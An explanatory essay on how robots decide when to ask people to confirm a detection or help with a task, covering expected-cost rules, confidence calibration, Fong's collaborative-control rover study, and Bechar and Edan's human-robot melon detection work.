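# How robots ask people to confirm an object or help with a task

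## What a robot can ask a person, and what asking costs

Robots that work around people sometimes can't identify an object or finish a task. Engineers can give such a robot better sensors or a longer arm, let it give up, or have it ask someone. Asking is cheaper than a new arm, but it takes up a person's time, and that person may be busy, out of the room or wrong. The robot's designers therefore have to decide what should trigger a request, how to word it, who should get it and what the robot does with the reply.

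In an invented example, a woman tells her household robot to bring her heart tablets from a kitchen shelf. The shelf holds two white bottles of the same size, with their labels half turned to the wall. The robot's software picks the left one and gives that choice a score of 0.9. The robot asks whether the left bottle is hers, and she says yes. Its arm then stops ten centimetres short because the bottle is at the back of the shelf, so the robot asks her to move the bottle to the front.

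Asking whether the left bottle is hers is a *confirmation request*: the robot already has an answer, and a person checks it. Asking her to move the bottle is a *help request*: a person has to do, guide or take over something the robot cannot do reliably. In this scene the requests also start in different parts of the machine. The *perception module* turns sensor data into claims about what is where, and it produced the doubtful identification. The *action module* chooses and carries out movements, and it ran out of reach. The *helper*, meaning whoever receives the request, contributes something different each time. Her "yes" leaves the kitchen as it was and changes only what the robot has on record. Moving the bottle changes the kitchen, so the cameras have to find the bottle again. (She might of course answer the question about the label by picking up the right bottle herself, which settles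 both.)

Two papers describe similar scenes. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), a robot faces three boxes of medicine and asks which one the user needs, describing each by its colour, position or printed name. A simpler version, included for comparison, asks whether the user means the object on the right with a colourful pattern. In one exchange, it repeats the question after the user has named the medicine. In *RAIDER* (2025), a language model checks a robot's planned actions by calling software tools. In its examples, an object detector finds two medicines, and a user distinguishes them by saying that Adriana's is the one closest to the plant. A distance tool measures 0.6 metres to the medicine. The robot can only pick things up within 0.5 metres, so the model reports that the action is not feasible.

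### Where requests arise in real designs

*Enhancing software module reusability using port plug-ins* (Paikan, Tikhanoff and colleagues, 2014) describes a table-clearing program that has the iCub, a humanoid research robot, make a simple request for help. The program is assembled from existing modules, and short scripts compare the distance of the nearest object with two limits. If the robot's hand can reach the object, the robot drops it in a bucket. If only its rake can reach the object, the robot pulls it closer first. If neither can reach it, the robot looks around for a human face and, when it finds one, says "Please put the object closer!"

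The program also waits a set interval after speaking before it speaks again. Otherwise, every new detection of a face could trigger the sentence again. The program needs no spoken reply. The person responds by moving the object, and the flag clears only when the detector finds it within reach.

Factors other than distance can also trigger a request for help with an action. *Associative Memories and Human-Robot Social Interaction* (Ferrer, 2016) describes a mobile robot that estimates how many steps its plan should take and asks for help when it exceeds that number or can find no path to its goal. It then stands still, which is the simplest *waiting state* (what a robot does between sending a request and getting an answer). The person replies with a command such as "spin left", which replaces one of the robot's own actions. The robot then goes back to choosing for itself.

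Newer designs have many more points where a request could arise. EMERGE-Policy, which Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built for robot manipulation, divides the work among several language-model programs called agents. A main agent breaks the instruction into subgoals, each with a test for completion. A perception agent finds objects and estimates their state. Verification agents check a movement's preconditions and then its outcome, and monitor agents look for deviations during the movement. In the kitchen scene, a request to confirm the label would most naturally come from the perception agent, and a request for help would most naturally follow a failed check that the bottle is within reach.

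EMERGE-Policy does not ask people to confirm an object or help with a task. After a failure, the main agent can retry, add a recovery subgoal or, if recovery keeps failing, rewrite the plan. Fang and colleagues list the kinds of decision it can make, including ending the task, but asking a person a question is not among them. The system has a message interface, but uses it to send the user status and results. Not asking is easy to defend for stacking paper cups, the task they tried on a real robot, because the success rate was 94% in normal conditions and 85% with changed cameras, and a fallen cup does almost no harm. It would be harder to defend if the robot were handling medicine. The perception agent's segmentation model outlined a "bottle with green cap" almost perfectly, but with occlusion, shifting light or ambiguous appearance it sometimes failed to detect items such as a "brown barbecue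 sauce bottle". The system compensates with three-dimensional geometry, which would help it find a second brown bottle but not determine whose it is.

At the other extreme, the robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) shows the user its plan before moving, which amounts to asking for confirmation on every task, however sure the software is. The user can revise the plan, for instance by telling the arm to swap the order of two actions. The arm's object classifier was right 85% of the time on 25 simulated objects, so the caution is reasonable, but a person who approves fifty plans a day will probably stop reading them. To ask only when it is unsure enough, a robot needs a numerical estimate of its uncertainty.

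### Confidence scores and calibration

Most detectors attach a *confidence score* to each answer. In an example from Paikan and colleagues, a script passes on a detected face only if its score reaches 80%. A score of 80% does not necessarily mean that 80% of detections with that score are correct. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, and *calibration* is the work of checking and adjusting the scores until they do.

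In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) call a robot calibrated if it succeeds on a fraction c of the trials on which it reports confidence c. They tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands, using simulated household-style tasks, and found that the models' confidence scores did not match their success rates. A standard correction, Platt scaling, uses trials set aside for the purpose to fit an S-shaped curve, with two adjustable numbers, that converts raw scores into estimated success rates. This changes the reported confidence but not the robot's movements. For OpenVLA, one of the models, the calibration error also depended on when the score was taken, falling sharply until about halfway through a task and then levelling off or rising again. Zollo and Zemel attribute the late rise to attempts that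 have already failed, in which the model can still give its next movement a high probability.

A calibration correction fitted in one place may not hold in another. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changing conditions, calibration often breaks when scenes differ from those in training. Confidence scores can then be too high or too low, depending on the kind of object, its size or the region. The wording of the search also matters. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) gave four detectors text descriptions of what to find in photographs of cowpea plants. On the same photographs, one detector, OWLv2, scored close to zero on a standard accuracy measure with "a flower" and 0.35 with "a closed bud". A household robot would need calibrating in the kitchen where it works, with the phrases its owner uses.

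A language model's stated confidence can be misleading. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked six open vision-language models to identify the causes of simulated robot failures. On failed grasps, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These were small models, and larger ones may do better, but that would need to be measured.

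### The expected-cost rule

With a calibrated score in hand, the choice among acting, giving up and asking comes down to arithmetic. Five quantities go into it:

- p, the chance that the detection is right
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong detection
- M, the cost of not acting
- c, the cost of asking
- h, the chance that the helper answers correctly

If the robot acts, its average loss is (1 − p)L, since it loses nothing when the detection is right. If it doesn't act, it loses M, whatever is in the bottle. If it asks and then follows the helper's answer, four outcomes are possible.

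| Detection | Helper's answer | What the robot does | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | "yes", correct | acts | ph | 0 |
| right | "no", mistaken | does not act | p(1 − h) | M |
| wrong | "no", correct | does not act | (1 − p)h | M |
| wrong | "yes", mistaken | acts | (1 − p)(1 − h) | L |

Weighting each loss by its probability and adding the price of the question gives the expected cost of asking:

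c + (1 − p)(1 − h)L + p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)hM

Under this rule, the robot takes whichever of the three options has the lowest penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 for handing over the wrong medicine, 5 for leaving the person without it for now, and 2 for asking a question. These figures are invented, and only their ratios matter.

| | Acting | Not acting | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, h = 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | ask |
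| p = 0.9, h = 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 5.3 | do not act |
| p = 0.99, h = 0.95 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | act |

With the better helper, asking is the best choice when p is between about 0.71 and 0.975. Below that range the robot should leave the bottle alone, and above it asking wastes her time. With h at 0.8 the range shrinks to between 0.91 and 0.96, so a detection at 0.9 no longer justifies a question. With the values used here, a helper who is right less than about 71% of the time is never worth asking.

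The algebra also shows that asking beats not acting exactly when phM is greater than c + (1 − p)(1 − h)(L − M). The left side is the loss avoided when detector and helper are both right. The right side is the burden of the question plus the extra damage when both are wrong. The damage term assumes that the two make mistakes independently, which may not be true, since a half-turned label can fool the woman as easily as the camera. People may also say yes more readily than no, in which case a single h overstates their accuracy when the detector is wrong and they should say no.

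Setting L far above M fits the approach of at least one robot-assistance system, *CarryOn* (2026). Its instructions to the language model warn that "Wrong-object execution cannot be undone downstream", while a report that the object was not found can be corrected.

If the detector's confidence is miscalibrated, the robot may act when it should ask. For example, suppose the detector reports 0.99 but is right only nine times in ten. The robot acts because it expects an average penalty of 1, but the actual average is 10, compared with 3.2 for asking.

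Pathak and Krishna trace this reasoning to the theory of the value of information. Their robot has already failed once and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The simulated helper is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. With these values, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold rises to 82%; at 6, it drops to 24%; at 10, the robot should never ask.

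The models did not behave like this. When told the cost of a question, one model asked on every episode at every cost, and another asked on only 19 to 29% of episodes even when the cost was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should be based on measured accuracy and stated costs, which in practice means that the model should not make it. They also found that h depends on more than the helper's knowledge. When the simulated helper gave the same information but described the cause with phrases like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" instead of the wording in the robot's list, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

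*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same minimum-loss logic to spoken or written instructions, which the robot can execute, ask about or refuse. The designer fills in a table giving the loss for each of these actions when the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the thresholds follow from the table. With Derner's values, if an instruction could be either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it only if the probability that it is clear is above 5/6. If it could be either clear or unsafe, the threshold is 18/19. The system executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions, and its average loss on household instructions was 0.28 per item, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. The tests used only text, with no robot moving, and each decision took eleven runs of the language model. Other planners don't assign losses and instead ask when a statistical method called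 conformal prediction cannot narrow the options to one.

### Decisions that follow one another

The rule covers one choice and one question. For a series of choices, roboticists often use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a hidden state, here which bottle is whose, and a set of actions, such as grasping, asking or waiting. Each action can change the state and yields an observation, such as a camera image or a spoken answer. Because the robot can't see the state directly, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Each step earns a reward (the costs above with the sign reversed), and the robot aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole task.

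The kitchen question is a very short POMDP. The robot starts with a belief of 0.9 that the left bottle is the correct one. If a helper who is right 95% of the time says "yes", the belief rises to 0.994, and grasping the bottle has the lowest expected penalty. If the helper says "no", the belief drops to 0.32, and leaving the bottle has the lowest expected penalty. Averaging over the two answers and adding the penalty for asking gives 3.2 again. In a longer POMDP, the robot could then ask another question.

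*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) sets up help requests this way for a robot exploring unfamiliar ground, watched by a remote *operator*, a helper whose job is to guide it. At each step the robot either carries on or asks for help. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful at that moment, two factors that most earlier methods ignore. The researchers trained a neural network to condense recent observations into a summary, which it uses in place of an explicitly calculated belief. From this summary, the network learned a *policy*, a rule mapping what the robot observes to what it does next.

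Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot while also checking its object detections. With fixed triggers, such as moving less than four centimetres in twelve seconds, the robot raised an average of 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session. With the learned policy, it raised 10.7 and explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and people reported a lower workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ measurably between the two. Most participants were novices, so the results are weak evidence about professional operators.

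### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for the time a person takes to answer. In the kitchen example, M grows while the robot waits, because the tablets are due at eight and a reply at half past nine may be useless. Jiang and colleagues note this limit in their own simulation, where operators responded at once, whereas real operators may delay or ignore an alert.

It also uses the same c for every question. The tenth interruption of an evening surely burdens a person more than the first, and some of that burden does not show up in anyone's work. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people did only slightly worse at their other task when a robot interrupted them, but they rated that robot as significantly less helpful and more distracting than one that did not interrupt. A designer who sets c from lost minutes alone will set it too low. Good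 timing can reduce the burden. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a robot that chose better moments to interrupt got the same amount of work done with fewer requests and less waiting.

Another omission is the option of looking again. A robot that can turn the bottle and read the label may not need to ask the woman.

Finally, the rule assumes that the helper answers only one robot. If one operator serves many robots, each question delays the replies to the others, so c depends on how many robots are already waiting. The delays are worst when a whole fleet runs into the same problem within a few minutes. Jiang and colleagues leave the case of a shared operator to future work.

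## A remotely operated rover that questioned its operator

Researchers were working on how robots could share an operator long before there were fleets of robots. In the late 1990s Terrence Fong, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted one person to be able to drive several vehicles from a distance, or to work with a planetary rover. He proposed that the vehicles ask the person questions, an arrangement he called *collaborative control*. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong (1999) described the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information, planning and capability" and proposed treating the human like the robot's other noisy modules. The robot's software has to cope with an operator who gives a wrong answer or no answer, just as it copes with a sonar that returns a false echo or no echo.

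In this sense the human is a resource for the robot, though the human still sets the overall goal. In *Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2001) let the robot modify inappropriate advice, but not the strategy behind it. In the doctoral thesis *Collaborative Control*, Fong (2001) claimed more broadly that a person can make up for gaps in the robot's abilities without having to reply at a critical moment.

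Fong built the system with Charles Thorpe, also at Carnegie Mellon, and Charles Baur of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It ran on two Pioneer robots, small wheeled vehicles with sonar and cameras. The operator drove them from a palm-sized computer, for instance by tapping a series of points on a camera image or a map.

### What it replaced

*Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, compares collaborative control with three older arrangements. Under direct control, the operator steers with hand controls while watching video. Under supervisory control, the operator breaks the job into tasks, gives them to the robot one after another and monitors the result. Under what engineers called fully autonomous control, the operator gives a more abstract goal and the robot does the planning. Under the last two, a robot in difficulty can carry on badly or stop. All three fail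 if the operator doesn't notice that the robot can't handle the situation, so someone has to keep watching.

When the robot's range sensors give conflicting readings about whether something is in the way, it can wait for the path to clear, but that may never happen. It can go around, which uses time and battery, or drive on and risk damaging itself. It can also ask the operator, who may see at a glance that the obstacle is tall grass.

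### One question from start to finish

In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur tried this in an office by putting a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle and the robot stopped. Sonar measures the distance to an object but doesn't identify it, so the robot sent the operator a camera image and asked, "Can I drive through?" The operator answered yes, and the robot drove on.

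After the rover stops, the module with the question sends a message to a program called the QueryManager. The message contains the question's text and image, and specifies whether the answer should be yes/no or a number. It also includes a priority, an expiry time, and the accuracy and expertise required of the person who answers.

The QueryManager orders waiting messages by priority, because several modules may have questions at once. With two robots, it also has to choose between them. A small indicator blinks when a question is waiting, and the QueryManager shows the most urgent question that suits this operator only after the operator taps the indicator. If a question expires before the operator sees it, the QueryManager deletes it. This makes sense for a moving vehicle, since an answer about an obstacle is useless once the robot has gone another way.

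The system uses three fixed profiles to judge who is suitable. A novice has a score of 30 for both accuracy and expertise, a scientist has 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and an expert has 100 for both. The drive-through question requires 50 for both. If the filter just compares the numbers, scientists and experts get that question and novices don't. The profiles also set how often the robot may ask, with the longest interval between questions for novices and none for experts. All these values are the designers' assumptions, and the system doesn't update them, so a novice's scores stay at 30 even after ten correct answers.

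The accuracy score corresponds to h, the helper's chance of being right, in the expected-cost rule, but nobody measured it. The robot uses the score mainly before asking, to avoid sending safety-critical questions to people whose answers it shouldn't trust. Fong and colleagues add that the robot may also need to weigh the answers it gets, for example when a novice answers a question about safety, but they don't give a formula. In the cardboard cat example, the robot accepted the operator's yes with no apparent weighing.

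If nobody answers, what the robot does next depends on the question. According to Fong and colleagues, it may raise its own level of autonomy and try to solve the problem itself, but for some safety questions it stays where it is until someone replies. Acting alone risks doing the very thing the robot was unsure about when it asked, while waiting returns it to the old choice of stopping. In *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) accept the first risk when one operator has several robots. They argue that if a single robot takes up all the operator's time, the others will need more autonomy or they will all end up blocked.

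### What the robot could ask

The system used about thirty kinds of message, including commands and status reports. Ten of the robot's questions, shortened here, show the range. Fong and colleagues divide their questions into safeguard queries, which concern safety, and task queries. Sorting the questions by what the robot lacks groups them differently.

| Question | Concerns | Accuracy required | Expertise required |
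|---|---|---|---|
| Can I drive through? (image) | perception | 50 | 50 |
| Is this a rock? (image) | perception | 0 | 50 |
| What is the top speed in this clutter? (map) | action | varies | 50 |
| Motors stalled: can you come and help? | action | 0 | 0 |
| Rollover danger: can you come and help? | action | 0 | 0 |
| Motion control is off: turn it on? | action | 50 | 0 |
| Safeguards are off: turn them on? | action | 50 | 0 |
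| Stopped before a collision: disable safeguards? | action | 100 | 0 |
| Too hot: what should the limit be? | action | varies | 0 |
| Low battery: what should the limit be? | action | varies | 0 |

Only two of the ten questions are about perception, although human perception was a large part of the case for the system. The collision question is partly about perception too, since the operator has to decide whether the danger is real. In most of the others, the rover asks for permission or a setting, and in two it asks a person to walk over. *A Personal User Interface for Collaborative Human-Robot Exploration* (Fong, Cabrol and colleagues, 2001) describes a handheld computer designed for astronauts working in the field with a rover. An astronaut could go and free a stuck wheel, but an operator on another planet could not.

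The rock question is the simplest kind of confirmation request. A module called RockFinder looked for patches of a certain colour, and the person decided whether they were rocks. The robot accepted any answer, however unreliable the person, because a mistaken yes only made it stay where it was. A surveillance test used a similar question. A parked robot compared successive camera images, drew a box around whatever had moved and asked, "Is this an intruder? If you answer 'y', I will follow him." The second sentence is good design because it tells the operator what the robot will do after a yes, which the drive-through question relies on a picture to show.

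### Eight people in a laboratory

*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) reports the main user study. Eight volunteers, six men and two women aged 23 to 38, each spent about an hour driving a Pioneer around a cluttered laboratory in Lausanne. Three had driven a robot remotely before. The researchers used a questionnaire to divide the group into novices, who had to explore the room, and experts, who had to get through a narrow doorway first. They set off some of the questions themselves, by feeding the robot false temperature readings or secretly triggering an emergency stop so that the motors stalled. They took notes and kept asking people to explain their actions.

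The researchers had considered measuring workload but chose interviews because numbers rarely show how people learn to use a system. The interviews revealed behavior that a workload score would have missed. When the robot stopped because of the simulated heat and asked for a new limit, two people set the limit as high as they could so that it wouldn't interrupt them again. A third raised the limit slightly and expected the robot to ask again. The question was meant to establish a safe temperature, but the first two people's answers reflected how little they wanted to be interrupted. Their choice was partly excusable, because the researchers had told everyone that the robot would suggest only values it had assessed as safe.

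Repeated questions annoyed people most. Battery voltage dips when the robot turns on the spot, so the reading kept crossing the limit and the robot kept asking about it. One participant compared the questions to spam and began to ignore the blinking light, assuming it was the same question again, and so could have missed a question about a collision. The QueryManager did not record what it had already asked. Fong and colleagues suggest a dialogue manager that takes timing and the user's preferences into account, but even a short delay before repeating a question, like the one in the iCub's table-clearing program, would have helped.

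Questions also came in bursts. One man was steering through a narrow passage when the temperature alarm went off. The robot asked him for a temperature limit, then whether it could drive through, then for a top speed. The speed was set to 38 centimetres per second, and the robot recommended less than 37. He stopped answering until the robot would not move without a reply. Any sensible estimate of the burden of a question would rule out interrupting a driver over one centimetre per second.

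Other complaints were about what the operator could see. The drive-through picture didn't mark the obstacle or the intended route, so one participant couldn't tell what he was supposed to judge. The researchers proposed drawing both on the image. Expired questions vanished without explanation. Three people noticed the light go out and wondered what they had missed. Another missed several questions and said afterwards she would have answered at once if she had seen the light. The robot kept a log of the dialogue, but people rarely looked at it.

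Novices said that the questions helped them understand what was going wrong. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering, but they too found the questions useful for keeping track of the robot. By the end there was little visible difference in how well the two groups drove. The experts may have been more annoyed because the robot asked them more questions. They had to get through the doorway, and tight spaces trigger questions. If the study used the published profiles, the robot could also ask them every kind of question, with no minimum interval between questions. Their annoyance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts need fewer questions.

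The filter may explain another result. Two people noticed that the robot asked "Can I drive through?" whenever it was in a tight space, so they began deliberately driving it at narrow gaps and answering yes. The other six never got through such gaps, which Fong and colleagues attribute to their not having discovered this trick. Under the published settings, though, novices would never have received the question. The two participants whom the researchers quote as having dealt with it had both driven robots remotely before, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, the filter kept the system's most useful question from novices, who needed it most.

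### Did the questions save attention?

The claim that dialogue lets a robot use human perception without constant human attention has two parts. The evidence for the first part, that human perception can help a stuck robot, is good but limited. With both the cardboard cat and the narrow gaps, the robot could not proceed alone, and a one-word answer got it moving.

The evidence on attention is much weaker. Everyone in the Lausanne study was driving the robot, so they were paying attention to it anyway. Opening a question also blocked the driving controls until the operator answered, so some people put off answering while they were busy, and others stopped driving whenever the light blinked. An operator no longer has to watch for every kind of trouble but does have to notice a small light, which several people missed. The tests with two robots are better evidence. In one, an operator drove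 both robots over unfamiliar ground outdoors, and the QueryManager put the most urgent safety question first. Fong and colleagues found that this made it easier to switch between robots, but they didn't compare it with driving two robots that asked no questions.

To settle the matter, Fong and colleagues propose having people do a second task while they drive, once with collaborative control and once with direct control, and comparing how well they do it. They also suggest choosing questions by how much information the answer carries. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and less if the robot can guess it. If the robot is already 90% sure of a yes, the answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, and the answer to the fifth battery question in a row carries almost none. Choosing questions this way would have removed much of the spam. It would not be enough by itself, because it ignores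 how serious a mistake would be, and a question with a predictable answer can still be worth asking if the unlikely answer means a crash.

Eight people are enough to find common faults in an interface, which was the researchers' aim. If a fault affects three users in ten, the chance that at least one of eight will run into it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. For a fault that affects one user in twenty, the chance is only 34%. A sample of eight is too small to estimate closely how common anything is. Two of the eight discovered the doorway trick, but even if the eight had been a random sample of operators, the true share could lie anywhere between about 3% and 65%. They weren't a random sample: five were trained in engineering and a sixth was a professor of computer science. An hour is also too short to show whether people get used to the questions over a week or stop answering altogether, which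 matters a good deal for the robotaxi operators who now give remote assistance for whole shifts.

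## Melon detection shared between a robot and a person

Fong's rover gave each operator a fixed accuracy score that nobody had measured. At about the same time, Avital Bechar and Yael Edan, two agricultural roboticists in Israel, were measuring how well people and a detection algorithm found melons, separately and together. Their studies cover only perception, and from the start they count the person's time against the system's performance.

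MIT Technology Review described a robot that harvests melons. A tractor pulls a platform slowly through the field while air blowers ruffle the leaves and cameras photograph the fruit. When the software detects a melon above a certain size, used as a sign of ripeness, a gripper lifts the melon and knives cut the stalk. The robot's builders reported that it detected and picked over 85% of the fruit in field tests on two varieties. However, leaves hide melons and the light keeps changing. *Human‐robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots* (Bechar and Edan, 2003) describes automatic detection in such settings as prone to low detection rates and high false alarm rates.

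### Four outcomes and four divisions of work

Suppose the software examines everything in a photograph that might be a ripe melon. Each object then has one of four outcomes.

| | Marked for picking | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe melon | *hit*: the robot picks it | *miss*: it stays in the field |
| Leaf, stone or unripe melon | *false alarm*: the gripper goes after it | *correct rejection*: the robot leaves it alone |

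A detector can always reduce its false alarms by marking fewer objects, but it will then miss more melons. Signal detection theory, which Bechar and Edan's group used in its later analyses, distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell melons from everything else, from its threshold, which is how melon-like an object must look before the detector marks it. Only greater sensitivity reduces both false alarms and misses. Suppose that the scores for melons and for other objects each follow a bell curve, with averages two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the detector marks 84% of the melons and 16% of the other objects. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation lowers these figures to 69% and 7%.

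The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work:

- **Person alone.** The person finds and marks every melon unaided.
- **Person with suggestions.** The algorithm proposes melons. The person approves the correct proposals, ignores the wrong ones and marks any melons the algorithm missed.
- **Robot with corrections.** The algorithm marks melons. The person cancels wrong marks and adds missing ones.
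- **Robot alone.** The algorithm's marks stand.

The two shared arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suggestions work like confirmation requests, where a mark counts as a melon only if the person approves it, so an inattentive person misses melons. With corrections, a mark counts unless the person removes it, so an inattentive person lets false alarms through to the gripper. Corrections also take less effort when the algorithm is usually right, because the person doesn't have to approve every correct mark.

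### The objective function

To choose among the four, Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human-Robot Collaboration in Target Recognition*, combine the outcomes and costs into one number. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a division is

V = aH + rR − bM − fF − kT − e(H + F)

The capital letters on the right are quantities, and the small letters are what each unit is worth:

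- H, M, F and R are the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.
- a is the gain from a hit and r the gain from a correct rejection.
- b is the penalty for a miss and f the penalty for a false alarm.
- T is the time the system takes, and k is the cost of each unit of time.
- e is the cost of an operation, such as moving the arm. Hits and false alarms both incur it, because the robot acts on every marked object.

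In the shared arrangements, the number of hits depends first on what the robot detects and then on how the person responds. If the robot detects a share q of the melons, and the person keeps a share u of those and finds a share w of the rest, the combined hit rate is qu + (1 − q)w. False alarms follow the same pattern. The function can therefore account for a person judging marked objects differently from unmarked ones.

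In an invented example, 100 objects include 50 ripe melons. A hit earns 10 points, a correct rejection earns none, and a miss loses 2. Each operation and each second deducts 1 point. The last three columns show the value of each division when a false alarm loses 1, 10 or 30 points.

| Division | Hits | False alarms | Seconds | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 45 | 2 | 200 | 191 | 173 | 133 |
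| Person with suggestions | 46 | 2 | 160 | 242 | 224 | **184** |
| Robot with corrections | 48 | 5 | 120 | 298 | **253** | 153 |
| Robot alone | 40 | 10 | 10 | **310** | 220 | 20 |

If a false alarm only sends the gripper after a leaf, with a penalty of 1 point, the robot should work alone. If the penalty is 10, having a person correct the robot's marks is worth the extra time. If it is 30, perhaps because the gripper tears up a vine, the person should approve each melon before the robot picks it. The switch from working alone to having a person correct marks comes at a penalty of 3.4, and the switch to approving each melon comes at about 19.7.

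The table keeps the robot's threshold fixed, but a designer would raise it as the penalty for false alarms rose. Leaving it fixed would therefore exaggerate what the person adds. If the scores follow the bell curves described above, the best threshold at a penalty of 30 would reduce the robot's hits from 40 to about 29 and its false alarms from 10 to about 4. Its value working alone would rise from 20 to about 100, still well below 184.

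The penalties for detection errors also differ between farm jobs. In *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*, a remote operator helps a robot find the targets to spray, and the system used 50% less spray material. A false alarm wastes a little pesticide, while a miss leaves a target untreated. The saving alone can't show that the system worked, because missing targets also reduces spray use, so the experiment also included the rates of correct and false detections.

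### What people and the algorithm achieved together

The group's first comparison of the four strategies appeared in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000). Adding a person cut detection time by 20%, the number of operations by 40% and net operations by 67%. The time saving is presumably relative to a person marking alone, since adding a person is unlikely to make an algorithm faster.

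In the 2003 study, people worked in a laboratory on images taken in the field. Bechar and Edan found that a person and the algorithm together detected 4% more than a person alone and 14% more than the algorithm alone, and that sharing the work reduced detection time. The algorithm alone therefore detected roughly a tenth less than a person alone. Its suggestions added only a little to what a person could find, and much of their benefit may have been speed. A 4% gain could easily be worth less than the operator's wages. The people in the laboratory also did not have to keep up with a tractor all day, as an operator in the field would.

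In the 2009 paper, Bechar and colleagues used the objective function to explore many combinations of human ability, robot ability and cost. A person working alone was never the best choice in the cases they tested. The robot alone was best when it was more sensitive than the person. These results come from a numerical model, so they describe how well an operator with the assumed abilities would perform, not how well actual farm workers performed.

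Edan's group later found in simulations that the time a person takes to decide strongly affects the result. In the invented example, if correcting the robot's marks took 150 seconds instead of 120, the value of that method at a false-alarm penalty of 10 would fall from 253 to 223. The person with suggestions would then score one point higher.

The best division of work can also change during the day, as the light fades or the operator tires. *Switching Between Collaboration Levels in a Human–Robot Target Recognition System* (Tkach, Bechar and Edan, 2011) presents algorithms that change the division in real time. In simulations, switching improved performance by more than 90% in some cases. Such percentages can be misleading because the function subtracts costs from gains, so its starting value can be close to zero. In the table above, at a penalty of 30, moving from the robot alone to a person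 with suggestions is an improvement of 820%, mostly because the starting value is only 20.

### When checking stops paying

When a robot detects melons well, the person has little to correct. Suppose the robot in the example improves to 48 hits and 2 false alarms, and checking its marks still takes an extra 110 seconds. A perfect checker could add two melons, worth 11 points each after the deduction for picking, and remove two false alarms. This would justify the extra time only if the penalty for a false alarm were more than 43 points. With better detectors, human checking makes sense mainly where mistakes carry very large penalties, or where the person can check a few doubtful objects instead of all of them.

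Checking can also fail because the suggestions mislead the person. Bechar, Edan and Meyer (2006), in *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems*, concluded that collaboration "will always improve the optimal performance of a single human detector". Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2007), in *An objective function to evaluate performance of human-robot systems for target recognition*, made the same claim for optimal collaboration, but the 2009 paper says "in general" instead of "always".

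An optimal operator would weigh each suggestion correctly and ignore useless ones, so extra information could do no harm beyond the time it takes to read. A real operator may accept a leaf as a melon because the computer marked it, and may search the unmarked parts of the picture less carefully, assuming the algorithm has already covered them.

Small changes in these habits are enough to reverse the ranking, which the basic expected-cost rule doesn't allow for. In the example, the person with suggestions approves 1 of the robot's 10 false alarms and finds 8 of the 10 melons it missed. If she approved 5 of the false alarms and found only 4 of the missed melons, the total would be 42 hits and 6 false alarms. At a penalty of 10, the value would fall from 224 to 136, below the 173 she would achieve without suggestions.

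Comparing total scores with and without the algorithm can't isolate this influence, because the effects of good and bad suggestions partly cancel out. A direct test would show two groups the same leaf, marked for only one of them, and do the same with a half-hidden melon. The difference in their answers would measure how much the mark influenced them. A designer could then use these measurements in the objective function instead of assuming that people check every mark with equal care.

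### From melons to neural detectors

The objective function doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a modern neural network as well as to the melon algorithm. The 4% and 14% gains don't carry over in the same way, because they depend on how that algorithm compared with the people who used it.

Huang (2020), in *Toward Robot Co-Labourers for Intelligent Farming*, reports a follow-up with strawberries. Thirty people worked with two neural detectors in random order. The researchers called the detectors Robot F and Robot Y, instead of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, to avoid biasing the participants. The table shows averages per session.

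| | Robot F | Robot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries detected | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| Strawberries missed | 29.0 | 43.0 |
| False alarms | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Interaction time | 472 seconds | 456 seconds |

Robot F detected about 65% of the strawberries and Robot Y about 46%. Neither was more accurate than a person working alone, so switching to neural networks had not by itself made the person unnecessary. Users felt that working with a robot would speed up the job, but the robots' times were compared only with each other, and the difference was not statistically significant.

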